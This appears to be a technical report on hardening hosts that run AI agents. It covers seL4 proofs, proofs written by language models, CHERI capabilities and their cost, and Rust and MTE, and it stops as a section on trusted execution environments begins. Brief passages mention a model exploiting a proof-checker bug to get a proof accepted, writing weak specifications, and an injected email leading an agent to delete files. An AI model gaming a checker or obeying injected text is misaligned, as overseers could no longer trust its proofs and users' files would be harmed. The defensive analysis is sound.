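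Splitting a system into modules reduces the effort of verifying it. If verifying one module with a specification of size n takes effort n², then dividing it into k equal modules reduces the total to k(n/k)², or n²/k, so ten modules would take a tenth of the effort. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would add up to more than the original one. The kernel's functions also depend on each other too closely to separate. LionsOS components suit this approach better, since most have fewer than 500 lines and seL4 enforces the boundaries between them. Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to finish in 2027, partly with automated tools.

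### Proofs that language models write

Language models could change how much work such proofs take. Google DeepMind used a system called AlphaProof Code to verify the cryptographic machine code that the messaging app Signal runs on 64-bit Arm processors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the system's agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of proof about the protocol and 5.3 million about the machine code. They flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review. The Indian news site ETV Bharat (2026) reports that the verification took four weeks. As a test, the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, and the system proved both faulty versions insecure.

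Anthropic and the company Theorem tried to prove a simpler property for many more programs. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that Claude proved, for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries, that the code would not crash under stated conditions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs. The proofs run to about 180 million lines and apply only to single-threaded programs in a simulated Linux environment on RISC-V. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of failed attempts.

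Neither project verified a kernel. A kernel manages the page tables and interrupts that ordinary programs rely on, and seL4's proof depends on many facts about data that all its functions share. Still, the results suggest that the labour of writing proofs will limit verification less than it has so far.

Nobody needs to trust the model that writes a proof, because a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. But the checker does not test whether the theorem states the right property. A model that writes its own specification could make it too weak, for instance by requiring that a signing function return something without requiring that it keep the key secret. At DeepMind, human experts reviewed every security specification. Claude derived its specifications from existing tests, which helps explain why they cover crashes rather than deeper properties.

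The checker also has to be correct, and recent events make that harder to assume. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) writes that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities, including some in the checker of Lean, the proof assistant that he created and DeepMind used. A model under pressure to get a proof accepted could exploit such a flaw, deliberately or not. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and users can run a proof through all of them. Claude wrote one of the four, along with a proof of its logical consistency, under heavy supervision from an expert.

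The seL4 proofs use Isabelle/HOL, so Lean's bugs do not affect them. Isabelle depends on only a small amount of code being correct, and a separate program can recheck its proofs. The seL4 Foundation advises anyone worried about the proof to worry instead about the assumptions about hardware and code, and the bugs found so far support that advice. If models begin writing large parts of the seL4 proofs, routinely rechecking them with a second program would be a precaution that takes little effort.

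## How CHERI makes every pointer a hardware-checked capability

seL4 keeps programs apart, but its proofs do not cover what happens inside a program. Suppose the mail-reading agent uses a tool, written in C, that extracts text from attachments. The tool runs as one process, and its memory holds a parser for the attachment format, the extracted text and the password for the mail server. The kernel treats all of this as a single address space.

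In C, a pointer is a variable that refers to something in memory, and on ordinary processors it is just a numerical address. A program can add to that number, and the processor will read or write at the new address as long as the page tables allow the process to access it. The hardware has no record that the pointer was meant for, say, a 64-byte buffer. One mistake in the parser can therefore expose or change anything in the process, including the password. Around 70% of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft's security updates fix are memory-safety bugs, according to *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture* (Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues, 2022).

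CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) replaces numeric pointers with capabilities that the processor checks at every use. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International have developed it since about 2010 as an extension to existing instruction sets. *Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions* (Watson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) sets out version 9 of the specification, which uses RISC-V as its base. Arm's experimental Morello processor adds CHERI to the Arm instruction set.

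### What a capability contains

On a 64-bit processor, a CHERI capability takes up 128 bits, twice the size of an ordinary pointer, plus one tag bit. Morello divides these bits as follows.

| Field | Size | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 64 bits | Where the pointer currently points |
| Bounds | 31 bits, combined with 56 bits of the address | The lowest and highest addresses it may access |
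| Permissions | 18 bits | Whether it may load data, store data, run code, or load and store other capabilities |
| Object type | 15 bits | Whether it is sealed, and with which label |
| Tag | 1 bit, outside addressable memory | Whether it is a valid capability |

Storing the address and both bounds in full would double the size again, so CHERI compresses the bounds by storing them relative to the address in a format similar to floating-point numbers. *An Introduction to CHERI* (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2019) explains that the bounds compress well because a pointer usually lies inside or close to the object it refers to. Small objects get bounds that are exact to the byte. The bounds of large objects have to fall on round addresses, so the memory allocator (the code that hands out memory to a program) must align and pad large blocks to keep the bounds from including part of a neighbouring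 object.

The tag prevents programs from forging capabilities. The hardware keeps one tag for every 16 bytes of memory, and no ordinary instruction can address it. Only an instruction that copies or derives a valid capability can leave the tag set. If a program writes anything else into those 16 bytes, even a single byte, the hardware clears the tag. The old capability's bits may still be there, but the processor will no longer accept them as a pointer.

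### The rules for making capabilities

Two rules apply to every instruction. Provenance validity means a program can make a valid capability only from another valid capability, never from plain numbers. Monotonicity means the new capability cannot have wider bounds or more permissions than the one it came from. Sealed capabilities and exceptions, which transfer control between parts of a system, depart from monotonicity in a controlled way.

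All capabilities therefore descend from a few that the processor creates at startup. These cover the whole address space and go to the firmware. The firmware passes capabilities to the boot loader, which passes them to the hypervisor or operating system, which passes them to applications. Each layer can narrow the capabilities it passes on. A program that tries to widen a capability gets either an immediate exception or a result with no tag, depending on the processor. Codasip's *Lets make a standard for CHERI RISC V* (2024), slides from a processor company, notes that version 9 moved towards clearing the tag.

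Capabilities also help prevent the kernel from acting as a confused deputy. When a program asks the kernel to read a file into a buffer, it passes a capability for that buffer. The kernel's own rights let it write anywhere in the process, but it can instead write only through the capability it received. If the program then asks for 80 bytes and its buffer holds 64, the write fails instead of corrupting the memory after the buffer.

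### A write past the end of a buffer

Suppose the parser asks for a 64-byte buffer and gets addresses 4096 to 4159. The next object in memory starts at 4160 and holds, at 4176, the path of the file where the tool will save the extracted text. A false length in a malicious attachment leads the parser to write a byte at offset 80.

On an ordinary processor, the parser adds 80 to 4096 and gets 4176. The page tables mark this page as belonging to the process and writable, so the processor performs the write. The attacker can repeat this to replace the path and make the tool save text of their choice in another file.

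On Morello, the write fails:

1. The allocator returns a capability with address 4096, bounds that cover 4096 to 4159, and permission to load and store.
2. The parser adds 80. The address in the capability becomes 4176, but the bounds stay the same. This is still allowed, because many C programs briefly compute addresses just outside an object without using them.
3. The parser tries to write. The processor checks that the tag is set, that the capability is not sealed, that it permits storing, and that the write lies within the bounds.
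4. The bounds check fails because 4176 is above 4159. The processor raises an exception before memory changes, and the operating system decides what to do, which usually means ending the process.

The attacker can still crash the tool, but cannot change the path. CHERI programmers call this protection spatial safety.

CHERI still allows writes inside the bounds, so an attacker can change a payment amount stored in the 64 bytes. The attacker can also overwrite a pointer stored there, but the write clears the pointer's tag, and the next attempt to use it fails. *Mon CHÉRI* (2024) points out that CHERI does not enforce type safety, so it cannot stop a program from treating one kind of data as another. CHERI also does not restrict what a correct program does on request. If an injected email persuades the agent to run a file-deleting script, CHERI does not stop it, because the script stays within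 its memory bounds.

### Pointers to freed memory

A capability remains valid after the memory it points to is freed. If the parser returns its buffer to the allocator but keeps a copy of the capability, and the allocator then reuses the same 64 bytes for the mail password, the parser can read the password through the old capability. Preventing this is called temporal safety, and it requires software support.

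The main method is Cornucopia Reloaded, which Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues (2024), in *Cornucopia Reloaded*, built for CheriBSD, a version of the Unix-like system FreeBSD adapted to CHERI. It finds old capabilities and clears their tags before the allocator can reuse the memory:

1. When the program frees the buffer, the allocator puts it in quarantine and marks it in a bitmap that has one bit for every 16 bytes, so the 64-byte buffer takes four bits.
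2. When the quarantine reaches a set size, the allocator asks the kernel to start a sweep. *CHERI-D* (2026) gives 25% of the heap, the memory that a program requests as it runs, as a typical threshold.
3. The kernel goes through the pages that contain capabilities. For each one, it looks up the lower bound in the bitmap. It uses the lower bound because the address may have strayed outside the object. If the bit is set, the kernel clears the capability's tag.
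4. After the sweep, the allocator can reuse the buffer.

The tags make this search exact by marking which values are pointers. On an ordinary processor, the search could not distinguish the pointer 4096 from the number 4096, and clearing the number by mistake would corrupt the program's data.

Earlier versions had to pause the program, because a running program could copy an old capability from a page the kernel had not checked to one it had. Cornucopia Reloaded uses a hardware feature that interrupts the program whenever it loads a capability from an unchecked page, so that the kernel can check the page first. The allocator can't reuse memory freed during a sweep until the next sweep ends. The kernel keeps a counter that goes up by one at the start and end of every sweep. The allocator can reuse a buffer freed at 6, between sweeps, when the counter reaches 8, but has to wait until 10 to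 reuse one freed at 7, during a sweep.

The parser can still use its old capability after freeing the buffer, until the sweep ends. Filardo and colleagues consider this gap tolerable because the memory has not yet been reallocated. An attacker usually wants the allocator to put something valuable at the old address, but the capability no longer works by the time the allocator reuses that address.

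In *PoisonCap*, Wang, Rugg and colleagues (2026) argue for closing the gap and identify a problem that matters more for agents. Many large programs have their own allocators. CPython, the usual Python interpreter, requests large blocks from the system's allocator and divides them among Python objects. When CPython frees one object, it does not notify the system's allocator, so the object never enters quarantine. Several of the agent runtimes described earlier are written in Python and would be vulnerable if a bug in the interpreter or one of its C libraries left behind a pointer to a freed object.

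In PoisonCap, an allocator fills freed memory with a special capability that makes the processor refuse access at once. Each of these capabilities has bounds, so CPython can block access to its own objects while the system's allocator keeps access to the whole block. The design also catches programs that read new memory before writing to it, which standard CHERI allows. Wang and colleagues have tested it in an emulator and on reprogrammable hardware. *PICASSO* (2026) instead links each capability to a record of its allocation, which removes the quarantine and makes sweeps less frequent. Neither PoisonCap nor Cornucopia Reloaded covers the stack, where functions keep their local variables.

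### Compartments inside one process

Memory safety stops many bugs from becoming attacks, but an attacker may still run their own code in the parser. CHERI's other main use is to limit the damage by dividing a process into compartments. The compartments share one address space, but each can reach only the memory it has capabilities for.

Suppose the tool's designer puts the parser in one compartment and the attachment downloader, with its password, in another. The parser sometimes needs the next part of an attachment, so it must be able to call the downloader without seeing the password. Sealed capabilities make this possible. A program can copy a sealed capability but cannot change it or use it to read or write memory.

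1. At start-up, a trusted loader takes a capability for the downloader's entry point and another for its private data. It seals both with the same label, say 7, and gives them to the parser. Sealing with label 7 requires a separate capability that permits it, which the loader does not give to the parser.
2. To make a call, the parser uses a special branch instruction on the pair. The processor checks that the labels match, so the parser cannot combine the downloader's code with somebody else's data.
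3. The processor unseals both capabilities and jumps to the entry point. The downloader now has access to its password, and the parser's code is no longer running.
4. Before it returns, the downloader clears any private capabilities from the registers, since the parser could otherwise use them.

The parser cannot jump into the middle of the downloader's code, for example to an instruction just after a security check. If a call needs no private data capability, a designer can use a sentry, a simpler kind of sealed capability that allows a jump to only one entry point.

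If an attacker now takes over the parser completely, they can still reach:

- **The parser's own memory**, including the attachment and the extracted text.
- **Memory that other compartments have lent it.** The parser can keep a copy of a capability after the call for which it received it. If it has permission to load capabilities from that memory, it can also use any that it finds there.
- **Every entry point it holds**, with any arguments. If the downloader accepts any server name, the attacker can have it send the password to their own server. This is the confused deputy again.
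- **Leftovers in recycled memory.** Wang and colleagues note that some research allocators did not erase memory before reuse, so code could search new blocks for capabilities that earlier users had left there.
- **The kernel, unless the designer prevents it.** CHERI checks access to memory, not to files. If the parser can make system calls and the kernel goes by the identity of the process, it can open any file that the tool can open.

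The last item means that compartments do not replace Landlock or a similar limit on files. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) also finds that adapting CHERI's hardware features to real software remains difficult, especially when isolating libraries securely.

Designers can put old code in a compartment without turning all its pointers into capabilities. *Software Compartmentalization Trade-Offs with Hardware Capabilities* (2023) describes a set-up on Morello in which two special registers limit where the current compartment can fetch instructions and where it can access data. A bug in the old code could still overwrite anything in its own compartment. Filardo and colleagues discourage mixing capabilities and ordinary pointers in one program, because programmers find the interactions hard to follow.

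### How CHERI's capabilities differ from seL4's

seL4 and CHERI apply capabilities to different things.

| | seL4 | CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| What a capability refers to | A kernel object, such as a thread, an endpoint or a frame of memory | A range of addresses, down to a single byte |
| Where it is stored | In kernel memory; the program uses a slot number | In the program's own registers and memory, protected by the tag |
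| What checks it | The kernel, at each system call | The processor, at each load, store and instruction fetch |
| How a program passes it on | Through the kernel | By copying it like any other pointer |
| How its owner takes it back | The kernel follows a record of which capability came from which | The kernel searches memory for capabilities to the freed range |
| Limits on processor time | Yes, in the real-time version | None |

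seL4's check took 124 processor cycles in Xu and colleagues' test, which is too slow to perform on every memory access. CHERI can check a capability during the memory access because the capability contains everything the processor needs for the check.

CHERI's designers accepted weaker revocation in exchange for this speed. seL4 can withdraw the agent's access to the payment checker and leave other clients connected, because the kernel records where each capability came from. CHERI keeps no such record, and its sweep removes every capability to a range of memory at once. This suits an allocator reclaiming the whole range, but Filardo and colleagues write that withdrawing access from one compartment while leaving another's in place would take additional software.

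A CHERI capability contains a virtual address, which the page tables translate into a physical address, so address 4096 can be a parser's buffer in one process and something unrelated in another. CHERI therefore relies on a kernel to manage the page tables correctly, and seL4 could be that kernel.

### The monotonicity proof for Morello

Compartments are secure only if no code can increase its own rights. Bauereiss and colleagues proved this property for Morello's instruction set using Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant also used for seL4. Testing cannot establish it because tests cannot cover every sequence of instructions an attacker could run.

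They first defined which capabilities running code can reach. The set contains the capabilities in its registers, any that it can load from memory using those, and any that it can make from them by narrowing, sealing or permitted unsealing. Privileged registers count only if the code can reach a capability with permission to use them. If the processor starts in state s and runs any instructions until it reaches state s′, the theorem says that

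reachable(s′) ⊆ reachable(s)

The code may lose capabilities along the way, but it cannot gain any. Five conditions apply:

- Nobody has connected an external debugger, and two experimental instructions that can set tags directly are switched off.
- The capabilities in the starting state are well formed.
- No exception occurs.
- The page tables keep translating addresses in the same way.
- If the code calls through a sealed capability, it could already reach the unsealed version.

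The theorem therefore covers a compartment until it hands control to another compartment or to the kernel. While the compromised parser is running, no sequence of instructions can produce a capability for the password.

To prove it, Bauereiss and colleagues identified four properties of single instructions. For example, any capability an instruction stores in memory must be derived from capabilities it already had, and every memory access needs a capability that authorises it. They showed that each of Morello's 409 instructions has these properties, then extended the result by induction to sequences of any length. Compressed bounds were the hardest part. Rounding a bound to fit the format can enlarge the range, so they had to prove that the enlarged range never exceeds the original capability's bounds.

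Arm's 62,000-line specification became 210,000 lines in Isabelle. The main proof took about 24 person-months, plus about 23 person-months of preparation. During this work, the team also found mistakes in the specification. An instruction that fills a block of memory with zeros lacked some of the necessary capability checks, so a compartment could have used it to erase memory it had no right to modify. Such an error in a finished design would have affected every chip that followed the specification. Arm fixed this and the other errors the team reported.

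### What remains to be trusted

The proof covers the instruction set specification, and Bauereiss and colleagues do not claim that Morello's circuits follow it. To check their translation of the specification, they ran a large set of Arm's tests on an emulator generated from it. The results matched Arm's own simulator in 98.1% of cases, and the team reports that none of the known differences affects monotonicity. The proof also assumes the processor runs one instruction stream at a time, although Morello has four cores. Like the seL4 proofs, it does not cover timing, so the state of a shared cache might still reveal something about the password to the parser.

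*Morello-Cerise* (Hammond, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) extends the proofs to interactions between compartments. It addresses the secure encapsulation of software components, which must hold even when a component runs alongside unknown code.

Protection against memory bugs depends on more software than the theorem does. Consider the property "a bug in the parser cannot change the save path". CHERI takes the parser out of the TCB for this property, but several other components stay in it:

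| Component | What it must do | What could happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | Give pointers to variables and functions the right bounds | A pointer to one variable could reach its neighbours |
| Memory allocator | Return exact bounds and hold freed memory in quarantine | The write at offset 80 could succeed |
| Kernel | Manage page tables and sweep old capabilities | A valid capability could lead to somebody else's data |
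| Processor | Check every access and protect the tags | An attacker could forge a pointer |

If a bug makes the allocator return the parser's buffer with bounds of 4096 to 8191, the write at 4176 is within bounds and the processor allows it. The monotonicity theorem still holds, because the parser has only used a right that the allocator gave it. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes how CheriBSD divides revocation between a layer of code in the process, which manages the quarantine, and a sweeper in the kernel; revocation works only if both do. In Filardo and colleagues' experiments, the quarantine code bypassed the access controls on the bitmap for convenience, although an earlier version of Cornucopia had limited each allocator to its own part of the bitmap.

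The theorem covers any instructions, including an attacker's, so a compartment's security depends less on the compiler that produced its code and more on whoever decides which capabilities it receives. If the designer lends the parser a capability for the tool's whole heap, to avoid working out which buffers it needs, and the password is in that heap, the parser can read the password without breaking CHERI's rules.

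## How much CHERI prevents, what it costs and where it runs

CHERI stops the parser's write at offset 80, but many attacks don't depend on writing outside a buffer. Two reviews of past vulnerabilities estimate that CHERI would have stopped about two thirds and three quarters of them, respectively. Both estimates rely on software as well as the processor.

### Microsoft's estimate

Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020), in *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, assessed all the memory-safety vulnerabilities that Microsoft received in 2019 and concluded that CHERI, combined with other defences, would have reliably stopped at least two thirds of them. A vulnerability counted as stopped if it would no longer have required a security update (Grisenthwaite, 2022, *Arm Morello Evaluation Platform*). If memory-safety bugs make up 70% of all the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixes, two thirds of them is a little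 under half of the total.

The estimate is theoretical, and much of it depends on temporal safety. Microsoft's later post *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) estimates that bounds checks and existing defences would have stopped about 43% of the 2019 vulnerabilities. Adding temporal safety for the heap, which protects against pointers to freed memory, would raise this to almost 70%. That protection was still under development at the time, so preventing more than a quarter of the vulnerabilities depended on unfinished software.

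In a talk with the same title as the 2020 study, Joly and Amar (2021) described attacks on a JavaScript engine that ran on CHERI. One succeeded because the engine's own allocator handed out capabilities that covered 16 KB instead of a single object. In another attack, they planted a bug that left behind a pointer to the stack, and used it to run code of their choice. According to *CHERI* (Watson, Chisnall and colleagues, 2024), such tests led CHERI's designers to seal every pointer that controls which code runs next. The sweeps that find old pointers still don't protect stack memory.

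### The desktop study

In *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*, Watson, Laurie and Richardson (2021) compiled more than 6 million lines of desktop software for CHERI in three staff-months. They had to change 1,584 lines, or 0.026%. Some of the changes fixed real bugs, including two places where the window manager read outside its own buffers. The team tested the software in an emulator and had few automated tests to run, so other problems may have gone unnoticed.

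They then reviewed past security advisories, mostly from the previous five years, and judged whether CHERI would have substantially reduced the harm. The table counts advisories for the first three rows and individual vulnerabilities for the fourth.

| Software | Reviewed | Stopped by memory safety | Stopped by memory safety or compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| X11, which draws windows | 11 | 10 | 10 |
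| Qt, a toolkit for building applications | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| KDE, a desktop with its applications | 28 | 4 | 12 |
| Five libraries for images, fonts and XML | 22 | 8 | 22 |
| Total | 72 | 26 (36%) | 53 (74%) |

Light Blue Touchpaper (2021) gives CHERI's overall prevention rate as 73.8%. Memory safety accounts for only about half of that, and the rest depends on compartments that the team sketched on a whiteboard but did not build.

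The imagined compartments also used Capsicum, a FreeBSD sandbox that restricts access to files and works without CHERI. Linux's Landlock sandbox could have prevented one of the KDE bugs, which let a malicious archive place files outside the chosen folder, on an ordinary processor. CHERI would make it practical to use many more compartments, such as one for each image in a document, because switching between them takes less time. The 74% is therefore an estimate by people who develop CHERI, and it assumes a redesigned desktop. The 36% is closer to what recompiling the software alone would achieve.

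### What CHERI leaves to other defences

When CHERI stops an attack, the program usually crashes. A crash in the X11 server would end the whole desktop session, whereas a crash in a separate image compartment might only produce a "broken image" icon. On a host that runs agents, anyone who can send an attachment could crash the parser repeatedly. If the parser shares a process with several agents, each crash may stop them all. The host can limit the damage by running the parser separately from the agents and skipping any attachment that crashes it.

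CHERI does not prevent mistakes in a program's logic. Sixteen of the 28 KDE advisories were unaffected by either form of protection. In one case, delaying an email switched off its encryption. In another, the desktop ran shell commands hidden in the name of a disk. CHERIoT (2026), a project that develops CHERI for microcontrollers, reviewed a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses and considered this kind of command injection unlikely on its devices. An agent with a shell tool, by contrast, routinely turns text into commands, and CHERI does not check whether the agent's owner wanted them.

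Secrets can also leak through timing. A reply in *microarchitectural attacks*, a discussion on Arm's community forum, describes any resistance Morello has to such attacks as "entirely coincidental". *BLACKOUT* (2025) proposes an extension that uses special capabilities for secret data to stop a program's branches and memory accesses from depending on that data. Without similar protection, code written by an agent might extract information about a signing key that another program uses on the same processor.

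CHERI's checks apply in the processor cores. A graphics processor or network card that accesses memory directly bypasses them, so the host still needs an IOMMU to restrict that access. This matters for a machine that runs its own language model, because the model normally uses a graphics processor or another accelerator. The desktop study left out graphics drivers.

### Interpreters and just-in-time compilers

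Agents often write Python or JavaScript, which needs an interpreter to run. Compiling that interpreter for CHERI protects only against memory bugs in the interpreter itself.

Interpreters are among the hardest programs to adapt to CHERI. Many save memory by storing compressed pointers, which leave no room for a capability's bounds. *Pitfalls in VM Implementation on CHERI* (2026) describes a port of the Ruby interpreter that needed workarounds, some of which slowed the interpreter.

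A just-in-time compiler is harder still, because it turns a script into machine code while the script runs. Its developers have to make it generate CHERI instructions and avoid giving any code a capability that allows both writing to memory and running what is there, since an attacker could use such a capability to insert new instructions. Jenkinson (2024) groups V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with operating-system kernels, with changes to 1–2% of the code. The FreeBSD kernel needed changes to 1.4% of its code, more than 50 times the desktop study's rate.

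As of 2024, CheriBSD had no memory-safe version of V8 or of OpenJDK, which runs Java programs. Both could run as ordinary Arm programs, without CHERI's protection inside the process. Gemini CLI, one of the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, runs on V8. A program that an agent compiles for ordinary Arm processors would also lack this protection. A host that relies on compartments must therefore control which kinds of program it loads into them.

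Tools may reduce the work of porting software to CHERI. *CHERI-PIT* (Musliner, 2026) describes a DARPA-funded project to port C and C++ programs automatically. The project aims to handle at least 80% of the task.

### The price of the prototype and the price of CHERI

Arm had one year to build Morello from an existing processor design, so the chip's speed reflects shortcuts as well as the overhead of CHERI. Watson, Clarke and colleagues separated the two effects by running part of the standard SPECint 2006 benchmark on several versions of the design in reprogrammable hardware (*Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture*, 2023).

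| Version | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| Morello as built, with a software workaround for poor branch prediction | 14.97% |
| With stores no longer delayed by a new check | 7.40% |
| Also with a larger queue for pending stores | 5.70% |
| Estimate for an optimised design | 1.8–3.0% |

A shortcut in Morello's design delayed some stores. Whether a store is allowed can depend on whether the value is a capability, so Morello sometimes waited for the value before proceeding. Newer Arm designs already handle this kind of dependency better. The queue was too small because Arm had sized it for 64-bit values.

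For the last row, the team compiled ordinary programs with every pointer padded to 128 bits and ran them without capability checks. This isolates the effect of larger pointers taking up more memory and cache space, which the team considers CHERI's main unavoidable overhead. The result is a projection rather than a measurement of a finished chip.

Programs also vary widely around the average. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) found no notable slowdown when Morello copied blocks of data, but a cache of a given size held half as many entries of a list made of pointers. Interpreters also use many pointers, so an agent's Python code could slow down more than the benchmark did.

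CHERI added less than 6% to the area of Morello's processor cores and caches. This figure slightly understates the area needed for CHERI, because the original design supported 32-bit programs and Morello does not.

These tests covered bounds checks but not sweeps for pointers to freed memory, which slow programs further. On an experimental RISC-V processor, *PICASSO* measured an average slowdown of 11% for CheriBSD's sweeping method and 5% for its own design. *CHERI-D* reports 13.3% for CheriBSD's method, 5.8% for PICASSO and 1.6% for its own. Both papers promote alternatives to CheriBSD's method, but that method was still faster than the alternatives on one of the benchmark programs. On the SQLite database, CheriBSD's method was only about one percentage point slower than CHERI-D. Protection against pointers to freed memory may thus slow programs more than CHERI's larger pointers do.

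As with seL4, the performance overhead would hardly affect most agents, but a 15% slowdown could matter for a coding agent that repeatedly builds and tests a large program.

### What people can buy and run in late 2026

The CHERI products closest to market are microcontrollers, which run small programs inside other devices. CHERIoT adapts CHERI to them by using 64-bit capabilities instead of 128-bit ones. Microcontroller memory is small enough to sweep often for pointers to freed memory, and extra hardware helps block those pointers.

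Commercial chips have taken longer than expected. In 2024, Watson, Chisnall and colleagues expected SCI Semiconductor to start shipping CHERIoT chips late that year. SCI's first ICENI chips were on their way back from the factory in November 2025, when CHERIoT (2025) announced version 1.0 of the specification, and SCI planned mass production for 2026. The CHERI Alliance's *CHERIoT 1.0 Specification Released* describes two processor designs, the simpler Ibex and the more powerful Kudu.

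These chips cannot run Linux or a typical agent, but one could hold the signing key and return signatures to a server. A memory bug on the server would then not expose the key directly, although the agent could still request a bad payment.

Larger processors with CHERI are further from commercial use. Codasip announced a 64-bit RISC-V application core with CHERI in 2023, but as a design for chip makers to license. Morello has the same basic core as processors used in cloud servers, but Arm supplied the boards to companies, universities and government laboratories for experiments. In the slides, Grisenthwaite left open what a future commercial Arm design might include. *CHERI under Fault Injection* still uses Morello as its example of a server-class CHERI processor. A server rented today probably does not have CHERI.

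RISC-V International is developing a common standard, called RVY, that would help chip makers and programmers work on the same design. Every RISC-V processor with CHERI would have to support RVY, and further extensions would be optional. The organisation's *CHERI Ratification Plan* calls for a test suite, a formal model and rules that let separately compiled programs work together. The specification was still a draft in late May 2026, when LLVM's *Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026) added the first support for version 0.9.8.2 to a widely used set of compiler tools. CHERIoT's developers want version 2.0 of their design to follow the standard.

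CheriBSD is the most complete operating system for CHERI. Its late-2023 release offered about 10,000 memory-safe packages, compared with 24,000 ordinary Arm packages. Some of the memory-safe packages had passed extensive tests, while others were only known to compile. The release protected user programs against old heap pointers, but its kernel had only pointer integrity and bounds checks. A use-after-free bug in the kernel could therefore endanger every agent on the machine.

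CHERI support is less unified on Linux. The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Roadmap for Linux* sets out a plan to unite separate efforts. The Alliance's *User space support* reports only initial work on glibc, the C library that most Linux distributions use. Developers can reuse many fixes from CheriBSD, but most of those were for desktop rather than server software.

### Rust and Arm memory tagging

Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. At run time, a Rust program checks array accesses that the compiler could not prove safe, and a failed check usually ends the program or the current task. Rust programs run on existing processors, and the language also prevents errors that CHERI allows, such as treating one type of data as another or keeping a pointer to a function's local variables after the function returns.

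The main obstacle is the amount of existing code, which Watson, Chisnall and colleagues estimate at more than 12 billion lines of open-source C and C++. CHERI can protect much of it with few changes, including libraries that their original developers no longer maintain. CHERI misses some type and stack errors, so *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* is too generous when it summarises the case for CHERI as memory-safety guarantees "comparable to Rust" at relatively little cost.

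In *Memory Safety at Scale*, Rebert (2026) considers how language models might change the case for CHERI. If their progress levels off and mass rewriting remains impractical, CHERI's value lies in protecting old code that is hard to replace. If models become able to translate large systems reliably, this part of the case weakens. Models have recently produced proofs for existing code, which makes large-scale translation more plausible, though a translation must also preserve what the original program does.

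Even if translating code into Rust were easy, systems would still need to contain hostile machine code. An agent, or an attacker who controls one, can avoid Rust's rules by writing in another language. A CHERI compartment restricts that code whatever language it was written in.

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) is a smaller hardware change than CHERI. It gives each 16-byte block of memory a four-bit tag and stores a matching tag in unused bits of the pointer. The processor can stop an access if the tags differ. Pointers stay the same size, most programs need little adaptation, and some phones already support it.

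MTE has only 16 possible tags, so a stray pointer can match by chance. If each attempt has a 1 in 16 chance of success and the host restarts the program after every crash, the chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts is 64%. An allocator can always give neighbouring objects different tags, which catches simple overflows every time. But code already running inside the process can change the tags on its own pointers, so MTE does not create secure compartments within the process.

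For an agent system built now, Rust suits new components such as a payment checker, and MTE can make existing programs harder to attack on processors that support it. CHERI offers stronger protection for old C code and can divide a process that runs untrusted machine code, but it requires hardware that few people have.

### Running seL4 on CHERI

*Spend Less Time Patching*, a promotional page from the CHERI Alliance, lists seL4 as part of CHERI's software ecosystem. CHERI would help with bugs inside the programs that seL4 keeps apart.

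Suppose a malformed request overflows a buffer in the payment checker. With seL4 alone, an attacker might take over the checker and approve any payment it has the right to forward, even though the kernel would still enforce its rules correctly. If the developers had compiled the checker for CHERI, the bad write would crash it before the payment went through.

The same applies to drivers, networking libraries and virtual machine monitors, none of which seL4's kernel proof covers. CHERI could catch a buffer overflow in any of them, and sweeps could catch some uses of freed memory. CHERI would not detect a checker comparing a payment with the wrong limit, or two drivers waiting for each other forever.

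How combining seL4 with CHERI affects seL4's proofs depends on how much of the kernel changes. Morello can run ordinary Arm code, so seL4 could in principle run on it with its verified C code unchanged. But programs running on that kernel could not safely use CHERI, because the kernel would not preserve the bounds and tags of capabilities when it saved a thread's registers to switch to another thread.

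A modified kernel would have to save full capabilities and set page-table permissions for loading and storing them. The existing theorems cover the old code on a machine without tags, so they would not automatically apply to the modified kernel. The verifiers would have to update the machine model and redo the affected proofs. Some of the changes would be in the assembly code for entering and leaving the kernel, which the present proofs assume to be correct.

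Compiling the kernel itself with capability pointers would require much larger changes to the proofs. Every kernel structure that contains a pointer would change size, and the relation between the C code and the specification would change too. CHERI would add little where the proofs already rule out buffer overflows. It would help more in start-up code or unverified configurations, where it could make a memory bug crash the whole machine instead of letting an attacker take it over.

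If one program stores a CHERI capability for address 4096 in a shared frame and another program loads it, the capability refers to address 4096 in the second program's address space. It gives no access to a third program's memory, because the page tables still apply, but it could let code in one compartment of the second program reach another compartment's data. The kernel can prevent this by forbidding programs from loading valid capabilities from shared frames or storing them there.

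seL4's integrity guarantee should survive the addition of CHERI in user programs, because CHERI's checks can only refuse memory accesses that the page tables would otherwise allow. That is an informal argument, however, and a modified kernel would still need a proof that it manages the new registers and permissions correctly.

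## How trusted execution environments exclude the host

seL4 protects a system from the programs that run on it. On a rented virtual machine, however, the host's hypervisor can read all of the memory, including that of a verified kernel. A trusted execution environment (TEE) reverses the threat model and protects a program from the system that runs it.

SEV-SNP is the current form of this technology in AMD's server processors. In its threat model, AMD (2020) assumes that the host's firmware, hypervisor, drivers, devices and other virtual machines are malicious and may be working together. The host still decides when the protected machine runs, gives it memory and carries its network traffic, but should not be able to read what the machine computes or change it unnoticed. According to *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023), TEEs in effect take the cloud provider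 out of the TCB, even though the provider still manages the application's life cycle. AMD is more cautious and describes the protections as goals in its document's disclaimer.

### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

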